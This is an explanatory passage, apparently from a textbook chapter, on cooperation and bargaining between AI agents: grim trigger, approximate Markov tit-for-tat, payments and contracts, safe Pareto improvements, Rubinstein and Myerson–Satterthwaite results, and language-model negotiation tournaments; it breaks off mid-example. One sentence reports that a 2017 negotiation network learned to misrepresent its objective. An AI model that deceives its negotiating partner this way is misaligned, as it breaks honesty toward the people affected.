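Some compromises hold without enforcement. If both friends expect to meet at the Bach concert, neither gains by going elsewhere. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is less secure, because an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5 instead of 3. Cooperation can still last if the partner would retaliate later, if the partner pays the agent to cooperate, or if both agents sign a contract that changes their payoffs.

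### Retaliation in repeated games

Suppose two agents repeat the prisoner's dilemma indefinitely and both follow a policy called grim trigger, which cooperates until the partner defects and then defects forever. Continued cooperation earns an agent 3 a round, or 3/(1 − γ) in total. Defecting earns it 5 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good if

3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

which simplifies to γ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. With γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. With γ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.67, so the threat is too weak.

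The discount factor can also stand for the probability that another round follows. If the agents know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Defecting in the second-to-last round therefore has no later consequences, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

The folk theorems generalise this calculation to show, roughly, that sufficiently patient agents can sustain any average payoffs the game can produce, as long as each agent gets more than it could guarantee itself against a hostile partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can guarantee itself 1 by always defecting. Prajit Dutta published a version for Markov games in 1995.

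These theorems show that cooperation is possible, not that it will happen. Always defecting is still an equilibrium. Another equilibrium, at γ = 0.9, has the column agent always cooperate and the row agent defect every second round, with any departure from this plan punished by permanent defection. The row agent then averages 4 and the column agent 1.5. The column agent goes along with this because permanent defection would give it only 1. Repetition can therefore turn a social dilemma into a bargaining problem over which equilibrium to play.

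### Tit-for-tat in a Markov game

In most Markov games, no single action means "defect". Cooperation is a long sequence of moves, and an agent has to judge whether its partner's moves fit that sequence. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, propose a method called approximate Markov tit-for-tat:

1. Before play, the developer trains two pairs of policies in self-play. The cooperative pair learns from the sum of the rewards. In the punishing pair, each agent learns only from its own reward.
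2. The agent starts with its cooperative policy. Whenever the partner's action differs from the one the cooperative policy would have chosen, the agent simulates the game after each of the two actions and estimates how much the partner gained by deviating.
3. The agent keeps a running total of these gains. If the total exceeds a threshold T, the agent calculates how many steps of punishment would cost the partner more than α times that total, where α is above 1.
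4. It follows the punishing policy for that many steps, resets the total to zero and returns to cooperation, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner that defects against a cooperator gains 2, and each round of mutual defection lowers its payoff by 2 compared with mutual cooperation. With α = 1.5, the punishment has to lower the partner's payoff by more than 1.5 × 2 = 3, so two rounds are enough if we ignore discounting.

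Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that a partner does best to cooperate with such an agent if, in every state, lasting cooperation is worth at least d/γ more to the partner than lasting defection, where d is the most the partner can gain from one deviation. In the prisoner's dilemma this requires 2/(1 − γ) > 2/γ, so γ must again be above 0.5. The proof assumes that the agent makes no estimation errors and that all cooperative policies divide the gains in the same way, which rules out bargaining problems.

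They tested the method in Coins, a game on a 5-by-5 grid. A player earns 1 for any coin it picks up, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The table gives average total rewards:

| Agent's policy | Agent, paired with its own policy | Agent, against a selfish partner | Partner, if it cooperates | Partner, if it is selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | −56 | 68 | 109 |
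| Selfish | 2 | 2 | −56 | 2 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 63 | −14 | 65 | 32 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 2 | −56 | 3 |

Tit-for-tat agents cooperated with each other almost as well as unconditional cooperators did, and their partners earned about twice as much by cooperating as by being selfish. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a new selfish learner against a fixed tit-for-tat agent, it learned to cooperate. Tit-for-tat also worked well in a modified version of the video game Pong, but training was too unstable to repeat the experiment with a new learner.

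*Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) introduces an agent that reciprocates while it is still learning, and reports that this agent led selfish learners towards cooperation in two-player and five-player games. Newer methods such as Advantage Alignment put reciprocity into the training objective.

### False alarms

Grim trigger did badly in Coins even with a partner that always cooperated. It compared actions instead of their consequences, so it treated any unexpected move as a defection, even when it was an equally good way to reach a coin. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat tolerates such moves because the partner gains nothing from them.

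Noise causes similar trouble in the prisoner's dilemma. If two grim-trigger agents each misread 1% of the other's moves, they have only about a 13% chance of still cooperating after 100 rounds. Ordinary tit-for-tat recovers more easily, but one misread move still makes the two agents take turns defecting until another error ends the cycle. During the cycle, they earn an average payoff of 2.5 per round instead of 3.

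A higher threshold T prevents some false alarms. With T = 3, one misread defection adds 2 to the total and does not trigger punishment, but the partner can also defect once without being punished. If the agent overestimates the partner's gain by an average of 0.1 per step, the total still passes 3 after about 30 steps, even if the partner gained nothing. Both agents then lose 2 in every round of punishment, and a partner that uses the same method may mistake the punishment for a defection and retaliate.

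Stastny and colleagues, who extend the method to other welfare functions, note that it requires knowing the partner's rewards during play as well as in training. An agent that misreads its partner's objective can punish innocent behaviour or choose a punishment that doesn't deter. Suppose the manufacturer's agent responds to late deliveries by ordering nothing for a week. It may assume that the supplier saved money by delivering late, when a truck had broken down. And if the supplier can easily sell the brackets to someone else, the pause hurts only the manufacturer.

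### Paying for cooperation

Payments can make cooperation attractive even in a single round. Suppose each agent in the prisoner's dilemma has to pay the other 2.5 if the other cooperates:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Defect | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

If both agents cooperate, the payments cancel. If only one does, the cooperator receives 2.5 and the defector keeps 2.5 of its 5. Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does, and any payment above 2 would have this effect.

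Payments sustain cooperation only if the agents have to make them. In gifting, an agent may give another agent part of its reward whenever it likes. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, cite a proof that gifting doesn't change the Nash equilibria of a game. For example, once the partner has cooperated in a one-round game, a selfish agent gains nothing by paying it, so the agent keeps its reward. The partner can foresee this, so it defects.

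A gift can still be worthwhile if the partner is learning. In 2020, Jiachen Yang and colleagues published a method for learning to incentivise other agents. According to *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), it chooses transfers to influence what the recipients learn. Suppose the row agent cooperates at random half of the time. Cooperating then lowers the column agent's payoff by 1.5 on average, so it learns to defect. If the row agent pays it 2 for each cooperative act, cooperating raises its payoff by 0.5, so it learns to cooperate. Each cooperative act is worth 3 or 4 to the row agent, which gains at least 1 after the payment. The row agent has to keep paying, because the column agent would otherwise learn to defect again.

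*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* also addresses how much reward agents must exchange to resolve a dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each agent keeps a share s of its reward and gives the rest to the other. Mutual cooperation still gives each agent 3, but an agent that defects against a cooperator gets only 5s, so it gains nothing by defecting if s is at most 0.6. In the bracket trade, a buying agent that keeps 60% would get 0.6 × (100 − p) + 0.4 × (p − 60) = 36 − 0.2p. Unlike an agent trained on the sum of the rewards, it would still have some incentive to bargain for a lower price. However, each developer would gain by secretly training its agent with less sharing than it promised.

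Binding promises don't solve the problem either if each agent can make them without the other's consent. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 result by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that such promises fail to produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both agents plan to promise 2.5 as in the table, but the row agent instead promises to pay 4 whenever it cooperates, and 1.5 if it defects while the column agent cooperates. Having to pay 4 for cooperating ensures that the row agent will defect. The column agent then does best to cooperate and accept 1.5, since defecting would earn it 1. This raises the row agent's payoff from 3 to 3.5 and lowers the column agent's from 3 to 1.5.

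### Contracts that every agent must accept

Christoffersen and colleagues prevent this by letting any agent reject the terms. In their model, one agent proposes a contract before play starts. The contract specifies a transfer between the agents for each state and joint action, and possibly a fee for signing. The transfers add up to zero. If all the agents accept, the environment adds the transfers to their rewards. Otherwise, they play the original game. Agents can still choose any action under the contract, so they can't break it, but the transfers reduce their reward for some actions.

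A contract under which any defector pays the other agent 2.5 produces the payoffs in the table above. Rejecting it leads to mutual defection and a payoff of 1 each, while accepting it leads to 3 each, so both agents accept.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the available contracts are varied enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the agents' total return. Subgame perfection requires that the policies remain an equilibrium from every state onwards, so an agent can't rely on a threat it would not want to carry out. The proof has three main steps:

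1. The proposer picks a joint policy with the highest total return and attaches a penalty to every deviation. The penalty is as large as the most an agent could earn in the entire game, so nobody deviates.
2. It sets signing fees that leave the other agents with what they would get by refusing.
3. It keeps everything else. It can't get more, because someone would then refuse, and any contract with a lower total return would leave it with less.

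In the prisoner's dilemma, the proposer would charge a signing fee of 2 and end up with 5, leaving its partner with 1, which is what the partner would get without a contract. The theorem guarantees the utilitarian outcome, but the proposer takes the whole surplus. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the transfers to make the result fairer, though this may reduce the total payoff. Letting several agents propose contracts can also reduce the total, because an agent can use one contract to put itself in a better position to refuse a later one.

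The theorem also assumes that all agents know the game, including each other's rewards, and observe the full state. The contract must be able to depend on every agent's action, unless the next state always reveals who deviated. Adding transfers to rewards makes sense only if the agents' payoffs have a common unit.

Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. In one game, Cleanup, agents eat apples that grow only while a nearby river is clean, and cleaning the river earns nothing. The contract pays an agent up to 0.2 for each piece of waste it removes. Training the agents' behaviour in the game, proposals and votes all at once worked in simple games, but in complex ones the agents settled on bad contracts before they had learned how to act under good ones. The researchers therefore first trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts, then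 froze their behaviour in the game and trained only the proposals and votes.

With this method, agents in the prisoner's dilemma reached the highest possible total reward, while agents that trained separately or could only give gifts did much worse. In the complex games, the method matched or beat one central learner controlling all the agents, except in two-agent Harvest, where the agents seldom got in each other's way and separate training did best. The central learner has to search through every combination of the agents' actions, which makes beating it less impressive. The researchers also wrote the contracts and left only one number to learn, so the agents didn't have to discover what was worth paying for.

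Contracts are harder to design when agents have hidden types. One approach is to offer a menu of contracts and let each agent choose. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) instead proposes offering every agent the same simple linear contract, which aims to give different types comparable benefits while maintaining total welfare.

### Tests with language models

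Tewolde and colleagues compared several of these mechanisms by having six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play four social dilemmas. For contracts, each model proposed terms, the models voted on the proposals, and the winning proposal took effect if the players accepted it. The researchers also tested a mediator, a program that chooses actions for any player who delegates to it. The mediator's rule is public. For example, it might cooperate if everyone delegates and defect otherwise.

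In the next table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulated population in which models that earn more become more common:

| Mechanism | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, own record only | 0.32 | not tested |
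| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all the mechanisms can sustain full cooperation here, so the differences reflect how well the models used them. Repetition did well after selection, even though it needs no outside enforcement. But selection removes the models that handle a mechanism badly, and a company usually can't choose which model its trading partner uses. In the unselected population, contracts also redistributed payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues report that one version of Gemini averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56 and was sometimes too generous.

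Under all these mechanisms, there is still an equilibrium in which every agent defects and any contract is rejected. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues, because that theorem depends on a single proposer who can make a final offer.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Even agents that can sign any contract may fail to agree on one because they expect different outcomes without it. In the uneven concert game, the row player may expect the column player to give in and go to Bach, which would give the row player 4. The column player may expect to get 2 at Stravinsky. A fair coin toss would give them 3 and 1.5 on average, less than each expects, so both refuse it and may end up at different concerts.

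In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements, which are agreements that leave no one worse off, however the agents would have settled the original conflict, and make someone better off in at least one case. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct such agreements by having the agents choose symbols and commit in advance to what each combination will mean.

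Suppose the friends' payoffs are in euros. Each writes "Bach" or "Stravinsky" on a piece of paper, and they have agreed on these consequences:

- If both write "Bach", they go to Bach, with payoffs of (4, 1).
- If both write "Stravinsky", they still go to Bach, but the row player pays the other 1. The payoffs are (3, 2).
- If the papers differ, they go to Bach with probability 0.4, in which case the column player pays the other 1, and otherwise they stay apart. The expected payoffs are (2, 0).

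| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 2, 0 | 3, 2 |

The column player's payoffs stay the same, and each of the row player's payoffs becomes 2 plus half its original value. This change doesn't affect which gambles either player prefers, so each has the same reasons to insist or give in as before. But the row player now gets 3 instead of 2 when both choose Stravinsky, and 2 instead of 0 when they fail to match. The players can sign this agreement without settling who would have given in.

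The column player gains nothing here, and payments between the two players can't change that. Meeting at Bach already gives the highest total, so both payoffs there have to stay the same. The column player's payoff there is 1, which lies between its other payoffs, 0 and 2, so stretching or shrinking the scale around 1 would raise one of those and lower the other.

The agreement also wastes money, since the friends get a total of 2 when their papers differ, although 5 is available. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling the unused gains to an outsider. The friends would always go to Bach, pay each other so that each ends up with their original payoff for what they wrote, and give the outsider the rest, which is 5 if the papers differ, 1 if both say "Stravinsky" and 0 if both say "Bach". An outsider who thinks there is a 20% chance of a mismatch and otherwise expects both to write "Bach"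 would pay up to 1 for this. At that price, each friend gains 0.50 whatever they write. The outsider must have no influence on their choices, and the friends must not learn the price before they choose.

In tests on random two-player games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made safe improvements much more common and more valuable. But several safe improvements are often available, and the players may disagree about which to adopt. Payments tended to make this second bargaining problem harder.

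Two papers apply this idea in other settings. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers someone who must decide which of two games other people will play, such as a designer choosing between two negotiation protocols. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) builds the improvement into the agents' programs, so that if their default strategies would lead to a wasteful outcome, the programs replace it with one that is better for both agents.

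All of this depends on agents playing two games with the same structure in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this assumption, but trained agents may violate it. A softmax agent makes more mistakes when the differences between its payoffs shrink, so halving those differences for the row player would make that player choose more randomly. The players could then mismatch more often in the new game than in the old one, and the column player could end up worse off.

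### What each method requires

| Method | What must be observable | Who enforces it | What can go wrong if objectives are private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | The partner's actions and what it gained from them | The agents themselves | Needless or ineffective punishment |
| Voluntary payments | The helpful act | Nobody, so the payer must benefit from continuing | Payments that are too small or unnecessarily large |
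| Contracts | The states and actions named in the contract | A court, a platform or the environment | Rejection of a contract that would benefit everyone |
| Safe Pareto improvements | The chosen symbols and whether the agents kept their commitments | Same as for contracts | An agreement that changes the agents' incentives or harms one of them |

Contracts are the best choice when an outsider can verify what happened. A court can check whether a supplier delivered brackets and the manufacturer paid for them, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether one of their agents had bargained in bad faith. Punishment can cover such behaviour because only the partner has to notice it, though it requires a long relationship. The two companies could reasonably use a contract for deliveries and payments, and rely on the prospect of future orders to discourage behaviour that a court can't easily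 verify.

Even a perfectly enforced contract works less well when objectives are private. A proposer may not know what its partner would get by refusing, just as the selling agent in the bracket trade didn't know the buyer's limit. The terms that earn the proposer the most on average may then be ones that some partners refuse, even though a different contract would have benefited both sides.

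## Negotiating when each side's objective is private

A contract can enforce a deal only after the agents find terms that both companies accept. The selling agent in the bracket trade asked for 99 because it didn't know whether the buyer's limit was 100 or 70, and half of the time it sold nothing. A buying agent with a limit of 70 could have said so to save the deal, but the seller would have had little reason to believe it. Bargaining is simpler when agents know each other's limits, and that case shows where bargaining power comes from.

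### Taking turns with nothing hidden

The case for the Nash rule drew on a game that Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1982. Two agents take turns proposing how to divide a surplus of 1 until one accepts the other's proposal, and each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal by a discount factor δ.

Let x be the share that a proposer gets. A responder that rejects becomes the proposer and gets x one round later, which is worth δx to it now. It therefore accepts δx or more, so the proposer offers δx and keeps the rest:

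x = 1 − δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ)

With δ = 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.526 and the responder 0.474. They agree in the first round, and the prospect of delay, which both want to avoid, determines the split.

Rubinstein also proved that this is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. Let M and m be the largest and smallest shares that a proposer could get in any such equilibrium. A responder never accepts less than δm, so M is at most 1 − δm. The responder always accepts more than δM, so m is at least 1 − δM. Together these bounds give M − m ≤ δ(M − m), which is possible only if M and m are equal.

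If the agents have different discount factors, the same reasoning gives the first proposer a share of

(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

where δ₁ is the first proposer's factor and δ₂ the responder's. In the bracket trade, with a surplus of 40 and δ = 0.9 for both companies, the price is 78.95 if the buying agent proposes first and 81.05 if the selling agent does. If the supplier needs cash soon and its factor is only 0.8, these prices fall to 71.43 and 74.29. The supplier's impatience costs it about 7 euros a box, much more than it could gain by moving first.

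People who bargain seem to follow a similar pattern. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers got lower prices.

A deadline changes the result, because whoever makes the last proposal can take everything. With δ = 0.9, the first proposer gets 1 if there is a single proposal, 0.1 if there are two and 0.91 if there are three. With ten it gets 0.343, still far from the 0.526 it would get with no deadline. A developer who sets a round limit should therefore check which agent will make the last proposal.

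### Why private limits waste some trades

An agent's reservation price is the highest price it will pay as a buyer, or the lowest it will accept as a seller. An outside offer can change the reservation price, as the rival supplier's price of 90 did for the manufacturer. An agent is individually rational if it never accepts a deal that is worse for it than its reservation price.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that some waste is unavoidable when these limits are private. Their theorem has four main conditions:

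- The buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent random numbers. Each can fall anywhere in its range, and the ranges overlap, so trade is worthwhile for some pairs and not for others.
- Both agents care only about their average gain in money.
- Each agent knows its own number when it decides whether to take part, and it takes part only if it doesn't expect to lose.
- Nobody else puts money into the trade.

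Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the agents trade if and only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost.

Suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile trade happened, the average gain over all pairs would be 1/6. A broker asks both agents for their numbers and arranges a trade if v exceeds c by at least t. To give them no reason to lie, the broker bases each agent's price only on the other agent's report. The buyer pays c + t, the lowest value it could have reported and still traded. The seller receives v − t, the highest cost it could have reported and still traded.

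With t = 0, the buyer pays c and the seller receives v, so the broker loses v − c on every trade. That is 1/6 on average, as much as the trades are worth. With a higher threshold, the broker's average loss is

∫ (g − 2t)(1 − g) dg, from g = t to g = 1

where g is the gain v − c and 1 − g is its probability density. This loss reaches zero at t = 1/4. The agents then trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4, and the average gain is

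∫ g(1 − g) dg, from g = 1/4 to g = 1, which is 9/64

The agents achieve about 84% of the maximum expected gain from trade, which is 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure satisfying their conditions can do better in this case. The agents complete only 56% of the worthwhile trades, but the ones they miss have the smallest gains.

Two agents can reach the same result without a broker. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied sealed offers in 1983, where the agents trade at the midpoint if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium the buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4, so they trade exactly when v − c is at least 1/4. If values and costs both range from 60 to 100 euros, a buyer with a value of 82 offers 78, and a seller with a cost of 74 asks for 79.33. They don't trade, although any price between 74 and 82 would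 have suited both. (The game has other equilibria, including one in which nobody ever trades.)

The theorem doesn't cover the earlier example, in which the seller's cost was known to be 60 and the buyer's limit was either 70 or 100. Trade was always worthwhile there, so the companies could have agreed on a fixed price of 65 without revealing anything. Two companies that are sure they have something to gain may do better with a fixed price than by negotiating, if they can agree on one.

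### Building the agent

A price mentioned in ordinary conversation could be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Bergemann and colleagues therefore give their agents separate commands for making an offer, answering one, sending a message, looking up past prices, waiting and leaving. Only the first two can create a deal, so a program can calculate the result without interpreting the conversation.

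Interpreting free-form negotiations afterwards is error-prone. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, reread three of 30 free-form negotiations that their software had counted as failures, and found that two had ended in agreement. In a larger study, Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, used a language model to extract the final terms, and had to correct four contracts in which an agent had written the price per unit instead of the total.

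The agent also needs rules for opening, conceding and accepting. Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes a standard formula for conceding over time. If a seller with a limit of 60 opens at 100 and has T rounds, its price in round t is

60 + 40 · (1 − (t/T)^(1/k))

where k controls how early it concedes. With T = 10, the prices are as follows:

| Round | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
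|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 90 | 80 | 71.7 |
| 8 | 74.4 | 68 | 64.2 |
| 10 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The seller accepts any offer at least as good as the price it would currently ask. All three versions reach the limit in the last round, so a partner that knows the rule can wait until then. Under another rule, an agent matches its partner's concessions. If the seller cuts its price from 100 to 95, a buyer that last offered 70 raises its offer by the same ratio, to 70 × 100/95 ≈ 73.7.

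Researchers trained networks to negotiate long before today's language models, though these early systems are now mainly of historical interest. In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues trained a network on human dialogues about dividing items, and it learned to misrepresent its objective. Chang trained one network to make offers and another to accept them.

Rewarding an agent only for profit during training already encourages agreement, because a failed negotiation earns nothing. If the developer adds a bonus of 5 for any deal, the supplier's agent does better by selling at 56, a loss of 4, than by walking away. If the developer counts losses as zero, the agent has no reason to prefer walking away to selling at 56. The reward should count losses in full, and a simple program should also block the agent from accepting any deal beyond its limit.

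A company may have records of past negotiations but no simulator to train in. The records don't show how a partner would reply to offers that nobody made, so an agent trained on them may come to rely on imagined replies. In *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen and Wellman (2026) train several models of the game on the same records and subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the models disagree. If one offer has a predicted reward of 10 and a disagreement of 6, and another has 8 and 1, a penalty weight of 0.5 reduces their rewards to 7 and 7.5, so the second offer is preferred. The method also favours strategies for which the records contain some evidence of how a partner could respond. In a game about dividing several items, with 500 to 2,000 recorded negotiations, it tended to find strategies closer to equilibrium than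 those found by the existing methods in the comparison.

### A tournament of five models

Bergemann and colleagues tested five models from 2025 as buyers and sellers of products listed on Craigslist and Amazon. Each agent saw the product's past price range and its own reservation price, but not the other agent's. Each of the 25 possible pairs negotiated over the same 600 products, for 15,000 negotiations in total. For 400 products the buyer's reservation price was above the seller's, and for the other 200 no price could suit both.

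If the limits are b for the buyer and s for the seller, and they agree on price p, the buyer's surplus share is (b − p)/(b − s) and the seller gets the rest. The deal rate is the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement. These are the averages for the 400 products where a good deal was possible, with the buyer's figure first:

| Model | Surplus share, buying / selling | Deal rate, buying / selling |
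|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% / 77% | 98% / 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% / 73% | 97% / 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% / 58% | 94% / 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% / 50% | 94% / 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% / 58% | 86% / 95% |

o3 bargained hard and still closed the most deals, and it got the largest share of the surplus, both as buyer and as seller. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up 55% of its remaining room to concede in an average round, more than any other seller. The high opening left it enough room to make large concessions and still sell at a good price. Buyers could pay less by resisting. o3 took 88% of the surplus against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 68% against itself.

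Conceding quickly did not make deals more likely for buyers. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up 67% of its remaining room to concede per round, the most of any model, and had both the lowest share and the lowest deal rate. Among sellers, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded least and also had the lowest deal rate.

These are correlations among five models. Bergemann and colleagues also recommended ambitious opening offers and gradually smaller concessions in their prompt, so some of the differences may reflect how well each model followed that advice. The seller always named the first price, which probably helps explain why sellers usually got more.

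Agents rarely broke their own limits when a good deal was possible. When no good deal was possible, sellers broke their limits in up to 2.3% of negotiations on average. But o3, as the buyer, got GPT-4.1 to sell below cost in 11.5% of these negotiations and got Gemini 2.5 Flash to do so in 9.5%. A developer who tests an agent only against mild partners could miss this weakness.

The deal rates aren't directly comparable with the lower figure of 56% of worthwhile trades in the uniform example, because the products had a different spread of limits and past prices gave both agents useful information. The models' offers may also have been less demanding than those of self-interested agents in equilibrium. If so, agents trained against the models could learn to ask for more, and agreement might become less common.

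### Training smaller negotiators

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself, then trained them with reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. The reward combined correct use of the commands, consistent offers and the agent's share of the surplus. The surplus score was zero both for walking away and for accepting a loss.

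Imitation made the agents more demanding. It raised their share of the surplus by 15 to 40 percentage points across both model sizes, both roles and two opponents. But when the larger model sold to GPT-4.1, its deal rate fell from 97% to 49%. Reinforcement learning then raised the deal rate to 99% and lowered the share to about 40%, close to its value before any training.

Multiplying the share by the deal rate gives the agent's average take over all the negotiations where a deal was possible. For the larger model as a seller, this was 0.38 before training. After imitation it was at most 0.34, because the share was no higher than 68% in any price range. After reinforcement learning it was 0.40, so giving up some of the share was worthwhile in this case.

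The smaller model's results as a buyer are harder to defend. Imitation raised its average take against GPT-4.1 from 0.12 to 0.28. Reinforcement learning then cut its share from 41% to 20%, so its take would have been only 0.20 even if it had closed every deal. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to a reward that favoured deals over selectivity, but the agent did worse on the very surplus that the reward was supposed to increase, so the training itself probably had problems too.

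The bad deals more likely arose because the reward did not penalise losses. When no good deal was possible, the smaller model sold at a loss to o3-mini in 4% of negotiations before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. The larger model stayed at or below 0.25% throughout. Bergemann and colleagues recommend explicitly penalising such deals and training against a wider range of opponents.

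### Comparison with an equilibrium

Liang and Xu studied a supply contract with two terms, a quantity and a total payment. The seller makes each unit for 30, and the buyer resells it for 60. The buyer knows whether average demand is 80 or 40, while the seller considers both equally likely. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played 2,160 negotiations of up to ten rounds against copies of themselves. These were part of a larger set of 9,840 negotiations. The prompts gave both agents the discount factors, which ranged from 0.4 to 0.9.

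Liang and Xu compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which agents respond optimally to each other and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. In this equilibrium, a seller that moves first proposes a contract that only a buyer with high demand would accept. A buyer with low demand rejects it and makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts in the second round.

| | Language models | Equilibrium |
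|---|---|---|
| Negotiations ending in agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of possible surplus, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of possible surplus after discounting | 66.2% | 96.4% |

The agents found good contracts but took too long. When sellers moved first, their opening quantity averaged 60.5, about midway between 80 and 40, so their offers did little to separate the two kinds of buyer. The discount factors in the prompt determine how much the extra rounds reduce the payoffs. Real agents may exchange ten offers within a minute, so the 66.2% measures how well the agents respond to a stated penalty for delay rather than what a company would lose.

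More patient agents got a larger share of the surplus, as Rubinstein's formula predicts, but the effect was weaker than in equilibrium. With discount factors of 0.9 for the buyer and 0.4 for the seller, buyers got 71% of the surplus, compared with about 91% in equilibrium. With the discount factors reversed, they got 40%, compared with about 13% in equilibrium. Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share to patience, but the four variables in their calculation explain only 15% of the total variation and don't include which company made the model.

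That omission matters because a model's results as a buyer in self-play also depend on how well it sells. When Alibaba's Qwen3-Max played against itself, the buyer got 91% of the surplus. But when Qwen3-Max sold to the leading OpenAI and Google models, it kept only 27%, so its success as a buyer in self-play came at least partly from its weakness as a seller.

Older models often signed contracts that lost money, with at least one side doing so in 36% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20% of Qwen2.5-14B's. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group of newer models and zero for the strongest group. In about four fifths of these errors, a buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. A buyer with uncertain demand has to calculate its limit for every quantity, so the program that blocks bad deals must calculate the expected profit of the whole contract instead of checking only the price.

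### What a high deal rate hides

When two language models negotiate, it is hard to tell whether a good result reflects one agent's skill or the other's mistakes. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces TERMS-Bench, in which the agent negotiates with a simulated partner. Formulas determine the partner's offers from its limit, urgency and aggressiveness, and a language model only puts these decisions into words. The researchers know everything about the partner, so they can calculate how well a nearly optimal agent would do.

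Each of 13 models played the same 1,800 negotiations. Here are some of the results where a deal was possible, counting a failed negotiation as a surplus share of zero:

| Agent | Deal rate | Average surplus share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.61 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.52 |
| Simple rule: concede 30% of the remaining room each time | 99.9% | 0.39 |
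| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.19 |

Doubao and the simple rule had the highest deal rates but got much less of the surplus than Claude. The models no longer had much trouble refusing impossible deals. When no price could suit both sides, 12 of the 13 models never reached an agreement, and the other did so in 0.17% of negotiations.

Every model earned less when the partner's messages revealed its attitude than when they revealed little. The loss ranged from 0.009 to 0.063 of the surplus. The messages never changed the partner's offers, so an agent could have ignored them. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led agents to concede too much and that pressure also disrupted their play.

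The agents' estimates of their partner did not improve over ten rounds. In another test, the researchers gave them the exact probability of each partner type, calculated by Bayes' rule. This closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the reference policy, but telling the model its partner's actual type more than closed the gap. It seems to have been able to use a known type but not a set of probabilities. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing even when told the type.

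The simulated partner makes these diagnoses possible, but it isn't a realistic opponent because it follows fixed formulas and isn't designed to mislead. An agent that does well on this test could still do badly against a partner that learns its habits.

### Trading one issue for another

Most real negotiations cover several issues, such as price, quality and delivery dates. If the agents care about them to different degrees, they can both gain by trading. Albayaydh and Zhao use an example with 100 units each of two goods:

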